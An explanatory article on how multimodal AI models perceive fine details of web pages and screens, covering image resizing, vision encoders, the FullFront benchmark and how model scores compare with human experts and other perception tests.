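# How well multimodal AI models see the details of pages and screens, compared with human experts

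## How does a model take in a page, and how does a person?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Many papers call it a vision-language model. Given a screenshot of a web page, it can summarise the page, answer questions about it, write code that rebuilds it, or identify where a mouse should click. These tasks depend to varying degrees on fine-grained perception, the ability to judge small visual details such as alignment, size, spacing, position, colour and font weight. Page-level perception is the same ability applied to a whole web page, document page or application screen. People have so far been better at it than models, and researchers measure the difference by asking both the same kind of question.

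*FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of the skills used to build web pages, includes a question about two buttons on a real site, "Enroll for free" and "View details". The model has to pick the one correct statement out of four. "Enroll for free" is on the left and has a solid blue background, which is easy to notice. It is less obvious that this button is no higher on the page than "View details", and that the two labels have the same font weight, meaning that the strokes of their letters are equally thick.

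### From screenshot to answer

The screenshot starts out as a grid of pixels, but the model may not receive it at its original size. Anthropic limits both the length of an image's longer side and the number of visual tokens, the units that carry the image into the language model, according to *Vision*, its guide for developers who send images to its Claude models. The limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for older ones. If an image exceeds either limit, the service shrinks it, in proportion, to the largest size that satisfies both.

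A newer Claude model receives a full-HD screenshot (1920 × 1080 pixels) at full size, but an older one receives it at 1456 × 819. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns developers against calculating the size from the edge limit alone, which would give 1568 × 882, because the token limit is stricter for ordinary screenshots. Long pages shrink more. By Anthropic's rule, a capture of a whole web page 1,280 pixels wide and 5,000 tall shrinks to 401 × 1568 for an older model and 659 × 2576 for a newer one, which leaves 16-pixel type about 5 and 8 pixels high, respectively.

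Other companies do this differently. OpenAI lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, the "high" setting allows up to 2,500 squares of 32 × 32 pixels and shrinks anything larger. The default setting, "original", leaves the image unchanged unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects images that need more than 30,000 squares. The tall page above needs 6,280, so "original" keeps it at full size and "high" shrinks it to a bit over 60% of its width and height. The older GPT-4o shrinks the shorter side of any large image to 768 pixels. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 4 models use a roughly constant number of tokens per image: 1,120 by default and 2,240 at the highest setting. At the default, each token would cover about 76 × 76 original pixels of the tall page. A test score therefore depends on the image settings as well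 as the model, since two testers using the same page can easily send the model different images.

The model's vision encoder then turns the image into lists of numbers the language model can use. Companies with closed models publish little about their encoders, but researchers can examine open ones. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) analyzes the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which cuts the image into non-overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 768 numbers. A learned projection converts these into a new list of numbers, called the patch's embedding.

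A stack of transformer blocks, the same kind of layer that language models are built from, then updates each list using the others. In this step, called self-attention, each patch takes in information from other patches in the image, in amounts that depend on what the patches contain and on their rows and columns. This way, the list for a patch on the edge of the "View details" button can include information about the whole button or the button beside it.

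Finally, a merging layer joins each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one visual token. Each token is a list of 2,048 numbers that represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which originally held 3,072 numbers. A full-HD screenshot becomes 60 columns and 34 rows of tokens, 2,040 in all.

The word "patch" can be misleading here. Anthropic calls a block of 28 × 28 pixels both a patch and a visual token, and OpenAI calls its 32-pixel square a patch and bills it as 1.2 tokens. These units correspond roughly to the output of Qwen's encoder, and the squares that Anthropic's and OpenAI's encoders start from may well be smaller.

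Computation is the main reason models don't use tiny patches everywhere. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of patches, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field for practitioners, describes the choice as a trade-off between finer detail and longer sequences. Designers also disagree about whether the number of visual tokens should grow with the image. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 produce one token per 32 × 32 pixels however large the image is, whereas Google's open Gemma 4 models use a fixed set of sizes. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compares the two approaches on documents full of tables.

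Some models have no vision encoder. In the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the larger models have an encoder of 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version uses a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters instead. That version takes in patches of 48 × 48 pixels and adds a marker for their position, and the language model relates the patches to one another. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares this kind of design with a conventional encoder, matching the input pixels and the number of output tokens.

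However the visual tokens are produced, they enter the language model in one sequence with the words of the question. In Qwen3.8, each visual token also has a whole-number row and column. If one of the two buttons sat four pixels higher than the other, an eighth of a token's height, both could still share a row number. The offset would then have to be encoded in the 2,048 numbers inside each token, as would the difference between a regular and a semibold letter, which at ordinary sizes is about a pixel of stroke width or less.

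In most models, the encoder finishes processing the image before the question plays any part, an approach that Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) call late fusion in *Vision language models are blind*. The encoder's output for the page with the two buttons is therefore the same whether the question concerns font weight or the text in the footer. Once the language model has the question, it can give more weight to some visual tokens than to others, but it can't get new ones unless it has a zoom tool, of the kind *ResVision* studies. With such a tool, the model requests a region, a program returns an enlarged crop, and the encoder turns the crop into new tokens.

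The language model writes its answer piece by piece, as it writes any text. On the FullFront question, the answer is one letter. In grounding tasks, the model has to find the place on the screen that a description refers to, and it usually gives that place as a point or as a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses an element. OmniParser, the Microsoft tool that Sun and colleagues used to find elements on their pages, recorded a link labelled "ALL CATEGORIES" with the box 0.69, 0.546, 0.79, 0.562. These are the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the page, so the link begins 69% of the way across and takes up a tenth of the page's width.

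Claude gives positions in pixels, counted from the top-left corner of the resized image. Suppose a button is centred at (1200, 400) on a full-HD screen, and an older Claude model works from a copy resized to 1456 × 819. If the model locates the centre perfectly, it will output (910, 303). A program that clicks there without converting the coordinates back to the screen's scale will miss by 290 pixels horizontally. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's service rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools, so developers have to resize them and convert the coordinates back.

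### How a person looks at the same page

A person sees only a small part of a page sharply at any moment. Sharp vision comes from the fovea, an area at the centre of the retina that covers about the central two degrees of the visual field. At 60 centimetres from a 24-inch full-HD monitor, that is a circle about 75 pixels across, narrower than many buttons. Outside it, acuity falls and crowding grows, as *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes. Crowding is interference between neighbouring shapes, which can make a letter that is legible on its own illegible among others. People compensate by moving their eyes. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports about three jumps a second, with pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds between them. People take in useful detail only during the pauses. According to *Current foveal inspection and previous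 peripheral preview influence subsequent eye movement decisions*, in each pause they inspect what is at the centre of their gaze and use the blurry surroundings to help choose where to look next. How the brain joins successive views is less clear, and *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* describes this joining as something that might happen.

People also seem to remember little between looks, because they can look again. Psychologists study this by having people copy a pattern. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), participants rebuilt on the right of a screen a layout they could see on the left. *The World as an External Memory* (Melnik, Schüler and colleagues, 2018) tracked the eyes of people copying a LEGO model. *Regulating Memory Use* summarises the general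 finding that people carry over fewer items per glance than their memory could hold, and carry more only when looking back becomes slow or awkward. None of these participants was comparing buttons, so applying the finding to web pages is an inference, though a small one. Someone asked about font weight would look at "Enroll for free", then at "View details", and then back again, remembering how thick the strokes were. For the height question they might follow the top edge of one button across to the other.

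A person directs their sharpest vision to the parts of the page relevant to the question, moving their gaze several times. A model without a zoom tool gets the page as one even grid, with as many tokens for a blank margin as for a button of the same area. The model does have an advantage when comparing two buttons, because its tokens for both stay available while it writes the answer.

### Three skills and two ways of scoring them

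Answering questions about pages draws on three distinct skills. Reading text means recovering the characters of a label, such as "Enroll for free". Locating elements, or grounding, means finding an element from a description, such as "the Enroll for free button". Judging relations means comparing elements by height, width, spacing or style.

The last of these depends on the other two but requires more precision. A click aimed at the centre of a button 120 pixels wide and 40 tall can be off by almost 20 pixels vertically and still land on the button. An error of four pixels can be enough to misjudge which of two buttons is higher. Exact bounding boxes for both buttons would reduce that judgment to subtraction, but they wouldn't answer the font-weight question, because a bounding box contains no information about the text inside it.

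Most tests of relations use multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. That accuracy needs to be compared with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and varies with the format. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues calculate chance level for each of their tasks. It is 50% for a yes-or-no question about whether two circles overlap, and 5.77% for naming the letter with a red oval around it. The second figure is lower because their three test strings have 15, 17 and 20 letters, so a guesser would get 3 right in 52.

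If a model can answer a share *k* of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so an accuracy of 70% would mean it can answer 60% of the questions without guessing. But guesses are seldom random. A model that can rule out two wrong options has a 50% chance of guessing right, and one that makes the same perceptual mistake every time can score below 25% if the test's writers made that mistake an option. Scores are also noisier on small tests, with a standard error at 70% accuracy of about 3 percentage points on 200 questions and 1.3 on 1,250. The human baseline, the score people reach on the same kind of questions, is subject to the same noise and also depends on who took part and how many.

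Click accuracy is the usual measure of how well a model locates elements. The model gives a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target's bounding box. A random click on a full-HD screen would hit a 120 × 40 pixel button only about once in 430 tries, so guessing hardly helps. Small targets require more precision than large ones, but a click at the very edge of a button counts the same as one in the middle. A model can therefore have high click accuracy and still locate elements too imprecisely to tell whether two of them line up.

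## How far behind human experts are models on web page details?

The question about the two buttons comes from FullFront's perception test, which has 1,800 four-option questions. Human experts answered 97% of the questions about real web pages correctly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 44.5% correctly. GPT-5.5, the best model on these pages, reached 86.8% in 2026, about ten points below the experts. How to interpret this gap depends on where the questions came from and who the experts were. Sun and colleagues describe the questions in detail but say little about the experts.

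### How GPT-4o came to write the test

Most of the questions are about real pages. Sun and colleagues collected 270 screenshots by hand and took another 355 from two existing datasets, UGround and IW-Bench. Each of these 625 pages has two questions, for a total of 1,250. Another 400 questions are about 200 synthetic pages, also with two per page. The remaining 150 questions each show two to four screenshots in one image, so the test-taker has to find the right screenshot before looking for the detail.

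Sun and colleagues made each synthetic page from a screenshot of a real one. OmniParser listed the page's elements with their text and coordinates, and GPT-4o used the list and the screenshot to write HTML. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, then reworked the code, with instructions to improve the layout and colours and make the page richer. Stock pictures from 15 categories, such as food, maps and logos, replaced the original images. The resulting pages look roughly as dense as real sites but have clean code and raise no copyright problems. They can also break design conventions, for instance by spacing a row of icons unevenly, which misleads a model that relies on how pages usually look.

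GPT-4o also drafted most of the questions, using more information than the models that would later answer them were given. For each page it received the plain screenshot, a copy with a box around every element that OmniParser had found, and the parser's list of coordinates and text. Sun and colleagues told it to write two questions with answers and to focus on details that people overlook, such as small text, slight colour differences, spacing, alignment and dimensions. They also told it to avoid options that differ obviously: "Each option should have a considerable level of confusion." Reviewers then checked all the questions and revised them for correctness and difficulty.

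A model taking the test gets only the screenshot, the question and an instruction to answer with one letter. Without the boxes and coordinates it had when writing the questions, GPT-4o scored 44.5% on real pages, beating only one of the nine other models that answered the full set in 2025. So the test doesn't seem to favour GPT-4o, and the answer key must depend on the parser and the reviewers rather than on GPT-4o's unaided perception.

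The two-button question illustrates what the coordinates are worth. Sun and colleagues print its four options:

- A: "Enroll for free" is on the left, higher up, and in a stronger blue.
- B: "View details" is above the other button, in the same blue but with a different font weight.
- C: The buttons are side by side and have identical font weight.
- D: "Enroll for free" has smaller type, sits on the right and is slightly transparent.

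The answer is C. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of the open model InternVL all chose A, which is wrong only about the buttons' vertical position. Sun and colleagues stress that the models overlooked the matching font weight, but the question can be answered without it. The buttons are level, which rules out A and B, and D puts "Enroll for free" on the wrong side. OmniParser's coordinates give the vertical positions directly, but a model without them has to look carefully at the image.

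The options in this question contain eleven separate claims, and misjudging one can be enough to pick the wrong letter. The share of wrong answers is therefore probably higher than the share of wrong visual judgments, for people as well as models. The test also partly measures the ability to understand confusing wording. For example, in a question about four social media icons on a synthetic page, the correct option is that the Twitter and Facebook icons "are further to each other than Twitter is to Instagram".

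All this makes these questions harder than most about a page. GPT-5.5 got 13% of them wrong, but GPT-4o and the reviewers tried to make them tricky, so the score doesn't mean that the model misperceives 13% of the details on a typical page. The experts faced questions from the same set.

### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The table gives the single-page scores from the latest version of the paper, which adds four models from 2026. The last column corrects the real-page score for guessing. The models answered all 1,250 questions about real pages and all 400 about synthetic ones, while the experts answered 200 and 100.

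| Who answered | Version | Real pages | Synthetic pages | Real pages, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 44.5% | 46.8% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54.6% | 53.3% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 58.2% | 57.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 62.8% | 64.3% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 84.2% | 86.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 86.8% | 84.8% | 82% |
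| Human experts | 2025 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 96% |

In the first version of this paper, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model with full results and averaged under 55%. A later version added GPT-5, which averaged under 60%. Using either figure as the current state of the art would overstate the gap between models and experts by around 30 points.

Most of the progress among the GPT models came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4o got 694 of the 1,250 real-page questions wrong, GPT-5 got 523 wrong, and GPT-5.5 got 165 wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar jump, with 197 errors. It and GPT-5.5 are the top two models, and they are too close to rank with confidence. GPT-5.5 leads by 2.6 points on real pages but trails by 1.5 points (six questions) on synthetic ones.

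Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have fallen behind closed ones. In the first version of the paper the two were about level, and InternVL3-78B had the best full-set score on synthetic pages, at 53.8%. In 2026, the best open model in the test, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, scored 24 points below GPT-5.5 on real pages. The smaller Qwen3.5-122B scored 58.5%, about the same as GPT-5 had.

For each model in the table, the scores on real and synthetic pages differ by less than 2.5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the final code for the synthetic pages, which could have given it an advantage on them, but it scored slightly lower on them than on real pages. That is mildly reassuring about how Sun and colleagues built the test. They also rebuilt part of FullFront with Grok-4 to check whether their choice of models had skewed the results, but that check covers only the tasks in which models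 write code.

Differences in settings could also distort the comparison between older and newer models. Sun and colleagues ran most of the 2025 models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next piece of text each time. They switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning but left GPT-5 at its defaults, which allow it to reason before answering. Their table of settings leaves out the 2026 models and gives no image resolution for any model. Some of the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 could therefore come from longer reasoning or larger images rather than a better vision encoder. This matters mainly to readers who want to explain the improvement, rather than just know what the models can do.

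The other is leakage. The first version of the paper linked to a public repository, so some of the questions and answers may have ended up in the training data of later models. The similar scores on real and synthetic pages don't show whether this happened, since both sets of questions belong to the same benchmark. Leakage seems unlikely to explain a jump of nearly 30 points in models from two different companies, but tests with newly generated images are a better check.

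The newest models in Sun and colleagues' results are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Surge AI's page for *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI tax agents, lists some later models' scores on Chartography, a test of reading specialised graphics such as candlestick charts and Sankey diagrams. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Chartography also requires professional knowledge and multi-step reasoning, so these figures don't translate into FullFront scores. The newest models may well be closer to the experts than GPT-5.5 was, but that is an extrapolation from the table.

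### Counting errors instead of correct answers

When accuracies are in the eighties and nineties, error rates can show the gap more clearly. On real pages, GPT-5.5 got 13.2% of the questions wrong, about four times the experts' 3%. On synthetic pages, GPT-5.5 erred 3.8 times as often as the experts, and Claude Opus 4.8 erred 3.4 times as often.

These ratios are imprecise because the experts gave only 6 wrong answers out of 200 (3%). Assuming the questions are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the real-page ratio runs from about 2 to about 10. The gap in percentage points is more certain, at 10 points give or take 3. Chance in the sampling of questions can't explain the gap.

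Some of the experts' six misses may be errors in the answer key. If all of them are, and the key is wrong equally often across the full set, then about 38 of GPT-5.5's 165 errors are also errors in the key. Its true error rate would be about 10% and the experts' would be zero. The gap would still be about ten points, but the ratio would be meaningless. The experts' high score also limits how many errors the key can contain, provided that they reached their answers independently of the reviewers. If the key were wrong on a tenth of the questions, careful people would have scored well below 97%.

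Guessing affects the figures too. Rearranging the earlier formula for random guessing gives *k*, the share of questions that a test-taker can answer without guessing:

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

For GPT-5.5 on real pages, this gives (0.868 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.824, so the model could answer about 82% of the questions without guessing. The experts' 97% becomes 96%. The correction reduces low scores the most. GPT-4o's 44.5% falls to 26%, so it could answer only about one question in four without guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an older open model, falls from 33% to 11% on real pages.

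Correcting for chance widens every gap by a third, because the formula divides by 0.75. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts grows from 10.2 to 13.6 points. The ratio of their error rates stays the same, because both rates rise by a third, from 13.2% to 17.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 3% to 4% for the experts. With or without the correction, GPT-5.5 makes errors about four times as often as the experts.

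There is good evidence that the 2025 models didn't guess at random, although the formula assumes they did. Sun and colleagues studied 200 questions that every model with full results, at least nine in all, had missed. If nine models had guessed blindly on all 1,800 questions, each would have had a 0.75 probability of missing any given question, so all nine would have missed about 7.5% of the questions (0.75⁹), or 135. The actual models did far better than blind guessers overall, so we would expect them to share fewer misses than that, but they shared at least 200.

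On some questions, then, models favor a wrong option, as they did option A in the question about the two buttons. A model does worse than chance on such questions, so the formula understates how many of the others it can answer. When a model rules out some options before guessing, the formula overstates how many it can answer. The published scores don't show which effect is larger. I would treat the corrected column as a rough guide, more useful for seeing how little GPT-4o could do than for comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8.

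### Who the experts were

The human baseline is a single table row labeled "Human Expert". Sun and colleagues don't say how many people answered the questions, what qualified them as experts or whether they could zoom in.

The human evaluators described in the paper judged whole pages, which is a different task from answering the multiple-choice questions about details behind the 97%. Five evaluators from various professional backgrounds compared model-generated pages with the original websites and judged which looked better and which conveyed its message more clearly. Evaluators also used a rating tool that showed a generated page beside its reference, and scored it from 0 to 10.

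The number of people matters because the 97% could be one person's score, an average, or the result of a vote. A group's vote can be much more accurate than its individual members. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right on about 97% of the questions. A typical expert at 90% would be only about three points ahead of GPT-5.5 on real pages. This case is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the published information.

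The experts' qualifications matter for a similar reason. Unlike the average website user, front-end developers and designers notice at work every day when a button is a few pixels off. The 97% may be a fair standard for a model meant to do a developer's job, but we can't infer much from it about people in general. It would also help to know whether the experts had helped review the questions, since they might then have remembered some of the answers.

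The experts could almost certainly enlarge the pages or scroll through them. GPT-4o worked from full-page screenshots, which can be long. If a page 5,000 pixels tall were fitted onto a monitor 1,080 pixels high, it would shrink to about a fifth of its size, and 16-pixel type would be under 4 pixels high. People could hardly score 97% on small text and font weights at that size. An expert could even have measured the gaps by opening the screenshot in an image editor. The models had only one fixed image, which may have been shrunk.

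Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. Someone choosing between a person and a model to check a page wants to know how each performs with its usual tools, and people can usually zoom. For someone studying perception itself, the comparison doesn't separate how well each can see a detail from whether each had the chance to look closely.

The last problem is that the experts and the 2026 models answered different numbers of questions. The experts took FullFront-mini, a subset of 350 questions, with 200 about real pages, 100 about synthetic pages and 50 about several screenshots. Sun and colleagues report the 2025 models' scores on both the subset and the full set, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took only the subset. The 2025 models can therefore be compared with the experts on the same questions.

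| Who answered | Real pages, all 1,250 | Real pages, subset of 200 | Synthetic pages, all 400 | Synthetic pages, subset of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.6% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 51.5% | 57.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52% | – | 58% |
| Human experts | – | 97% | – | 96% |

The subset seems to be slightly harder for models. The ten models with scores on both sets did, on average, 1.4 points worse on the subset for real pages and 3.1 points worse for synthetic ones. GPT-5 lost the most, almost 7 points on real pages and 9 on synthetic ones. On the questions that the experts answered, it was 45.5 points behind them on real pages, compared with 39 using its full-set score, and it no longer beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

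The same could apply to GPT-5.5. If it lost 1.4 points on the subset, as the average model did, it would be just under 12 points behind the experts on real pages. If it lost as much as GPT-5, it would be about 17 points behind. GPT-5.5 has already answered all 1,800 questions, so finding the true figure requires no new experiment. Sun and colleagues plan to release the questions and the models' outputs, and anyone could then score GPT-5.5 on the 350 questions the experts answered.

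## Do other tests of basic perception find the same gap?

On most other tests of simple vision, models trail people by more than they do on web pages, often by around 40 points. The people in these comparisons are mostly students, online participants and paid annotators, so the gap doesn't come from comparing models with professional designers. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because some research teams chose their questions based on models' failures.

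*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) and *The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) use shapes and letters drawn by programs, much like the overlapping circles and circled letters in BlindTest (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues). In late 2024, a team of vision scientists gave three models 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories. More recent tests are more varied. Each question in *PerceptionBench* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) isolates one skill, such as counting or judging depth. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses images from the web and includes only questions that ordinary adults could answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has questions about things a viewer must infer from images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars.

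The table gives the best model on each test. The PerceptionBench figure comes from the official leaderboard of September 21, 2026, which *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces.

| Test | Questions | People | People's score | Best model | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do You See Me | 2,612 | 15 participants | 95.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 54.5% |
| Percept-V | 6,000 | 16 college students | 95.4% | o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (2025) | 56.8% |
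| 51 neuropsychological tests | 1,586 | Healthy adults, including 60 tested online | Differs by test | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Clinically impaired on 16 to 18 of 50 tests |
| PerceptionBench | 3,000 | – | – | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 59.7% |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | 3 ordinary adults per question | Condition of entry | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 65.6%, with three tries |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 20 paid annotators | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 53.6% |

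### What the scores depend on

The people who took Do You See Me typed their answers to two questions per difficulty setting, after practising on seven examples for each task. Eight of the eleven models averaged below 50%, and GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged slightly above it, although Kanade and Ganu write that the top models average below 50%. Scores varied widely between tasks. One task shows a group of flat shapes and asks which of four options matches it, when the other three differ slightly, for example in size or rotation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.7% on this task, and people scored 98.2%. On letters in rendered three-dimensional scenes, no model scored above 23%, and people scored 99.6%.

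About three-quarters of these questions require a typed number or text, which is harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. When Kanade and Ganu turned one such task, identifying and counting shapes, into multiple choice, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. Blind guessing could explain the whole rise. If the new version had four options, a model that could answer 23.2% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 42.4%. Kanade and Ganu instead conclude that the model was exploiting cues in the options. Because guessing raises multiple-choice scores, it is best to compare typed-answer scores with FullFront scores corrected for chance. For GPT-5.5 on real pages, the corrected score is 82% rather than 86.8%.

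Percept-V has the cleanest comparison with people, because Ghosh and colleagues scored the models on the same questions that students answered. The students had no time limit, were told to zoom in on small images, and each spent about an hour on 30 questions. Some tasks were easy for both students and models. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes listing the grid cells that contained a green circle. In the hardest task, the test-taker sees some coloured shapes and has to write "yes" or "no" for each of 20 colours. The students got 90% of these questions right and the best model got 6.7%.

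That difference looks so large partly because one mistake in a list of 20 answers makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes on different colours are independent, the students' 90% of lists correct means they got 99.5% of colours right, and the model's 6.7% means it got about 87% right. The model would then be making over 20 times as many mistakes as the students. FullFront's options have a milder version of this problem, since each one combines several claims.

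The gap in average scores also depends on the range of difficulty tested. Ghosh and colleagues made ten images for each size from 1 to 20 in every task, where size usually means the number of objects. For several skills, the reasoning models were close to perfect on the smallest images and got rapidly worse as objects were added. If the researchers had stopped at size 5, the gap would probably have been much smaller. If they had continued to size 40, it would have been larger, unless people had begun to struggle too.

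Using the neuropsychological tests avoids some of these choices. Clinicians had used many of them on patients for years, so 24 of the 51 already had published norms for healthy adults. The vision scientists collected norms for the other 27 online from 60 people aged 18 to 63. Clinicians usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. Of the 50 tests with a known standard deviation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored below this threshold on 18, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on 16.

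The models struggled to compare the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, and to handle overlapping shapes. Comparing lengths and sizes is also the skill a web designer needs most. The models were slightly better than people at recognising ordinary objects. Under the rule for impairment, a couple of mistakes can count as a deficit on a test where nearly everyone gets full marks. Even so, it is informative that existing tests by clinicians and psychologists found serious weaknesses in only about a third of cases. All three models date from 2024, so the results describe what models lacked then.

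Humanity's Sixth Sense is further from page-level perception than the other tests. Guo and colleagues rejected tasks that could be solved just by seeing the image clearly enough. They still attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers, pooled across models, to perception, such as misidentifying an object or misjudging which way it was facing. Another 21% came from missing a decisive visual cue, which they classify as a failure of inference, though some readers would count it as perceptual too. Reasoning errors made up only 5%. The gap also appears on still images alone, without the videos, where the annotators scored 94.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6%.

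### Choosing questions that models fail

Su and colleagues are the most open about favoring questions that models get wrong. After checking that people could answer a question, they ran models on it and dropped it if the models had "saturated" it, meaning roughly that the models already answered it reliably. They don't say which models they used for this, where they set the threshold, or how many questions they dropped.

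The effect can be large. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of some pool of questions correctly. The researchers keep all the questions it misses, but only a share *s* of those it gets right. Its score on the remaining questions is

*a*′ = *sa* / (*sa* + 1 − *a*).

Suppose a model answers 87% of a pool of questions correctly, about what GPT-5.5 managed on real web pages, and researchers keep every question it got wrong but only one in five of those it got right. Its score drops to 0.174 / 0.304, or 57%. People who got 97% of the full pool right would still get about 97% of the remaining questions right, provided that their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The gap would grow from 10 points to 40 without any change in what the model can see.

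Screening lowers scores most for the models used to do it. It lowers other models' scores to the extent that they fail the same questions, so a newer model that has fixed those failures is affected less. If the screening used models from the same generation as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.2% on HumanSightBench, it lowers that generation's scores more than GPT-6 Astra's.

HumanSightBench also selects questions by whether people can answer them. Three ordinary adults, who could zoom but had 60 seconds per question, each had to answer correctly on their own. When one answered an otherwise valid question wrongly, Su and colleagues kept the question only after another review. This guarantees that the questions are fair, but it filters out most human mistakes, so it doesn't produce a human baseline. A new group of adults would probably score somewhat below 100%, since some questions will have passed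 through luck. Su and colleagues therefore report no overall human score.

Their scoring, by contrast, favors the models, because a model gets credit if any of three tries is correct and the human reviewers had no such allowance. If GPT-6 Astra's tries were equally likely to succeed on every question, its 65.6% would correspond to only 30% on a single try. If it gave the same answer each time, its single-try score would also be 65.6%. The true single-try score is somewhere between the two. The selection of questions and the scoring rule distort the gap in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

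Two other teams used models' failures less directly. Kanade and Ganu set each task's difficulty range by observing where GPT-4o began to fail often. Lin and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake in models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks, sorted these mistakes into types, and wrote new questions for the ten perceptual skills they identified. These questions therefore concentrate on known weak spots, even if no model saw a question before it entered the test. Su and colleagues note that human reviewers checked the questions. But PerceptionBench's leaderboard ranks only models, so the benchmark doesn't by itself measure a gap with people.

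Percept-V and Humanity's Sixth Sense don't appear to have this problem. Ghosh and colleagues had expected models to solve their tasks easily, and their scripts produced the same number of images at every size. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of their 3,466 initial tasks, but they describe a filter in which human reviewers had to agree unanimously. That favours people by removing tasks on which they would disagree, but it doesn't select tasks because models fail them.

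On both tests, the best model scored almost 40 points below people. Selecting questions that models fail therefore can't fully explain gaps this large, though it is a good reason not to treat HumanSightBench's 65.6% as a typical success rate on everyday images.

### Has progress been slower than on web pages?

Progress on basic perception appears to have been much slower, though this may be misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on real web pages but 55.8% on PerceptionBench, where it came fifth. Scores among the top models in the table have also hardly risen in two years. A model from December 2024 scored 54.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%.

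But these are different tests. Research teams usually want a benchmark to be hard for the models available when they write it, and may not publish one that isn't. So new benchmarks tend to start with a best score of around 50 or 60%, however good the models have become. Measuring the pace of progress requires testing older and newer models on the same benchmark.

Models are improving fast on such comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on Humanity's Sixth Sense and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, a rise of about 24 points. The same two models are 28 points apart on HumanSightBench, although the screening may exaggerate that difference. On real web pages, scores rose 29 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models also improved on Humanity's Sixth Sense, from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5.

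The gains aren't uniform. GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, scored only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Sol models didn't reach 46.6% until GPT-6.1 Sol. Overall, though, scores on the elementary tests seem to be still rising, as scores on the web page test were about a generation earlier, but they have further to go.

GPT-5.5 does much better on web pages, for reasons that are only partly clear. Multiple choice accounts for a few points of the difference, as the correction for guessing shows. The mix of skills accounts for some more, since PerceptionBench includes questions designed to provoke hallucination, on which GPT-5.5 scored 34.7%, and FullFront has no such category. But GPT-5.5 also scored only about 66% on locating and comparing things, the PerceptionBench skills closest to questions about buttons and gaps. PerceptionBench's focus on known weak spots probably lowers that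 figure, but there is no way to tell by how much.

Training is another possible explanation. AI companies want models that can operate computers, so they have a reason to train on screenshots. Web pages are also convenient to train on, because the code behind a page records the exact position, size and font of every element, and a program can turn that into questions with reliable answers. Photographs have no such record. Screens aren't inherently easy, though. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) found that almost all models did worst on interface screenshots, with GPT-5.4 among the exceptions.

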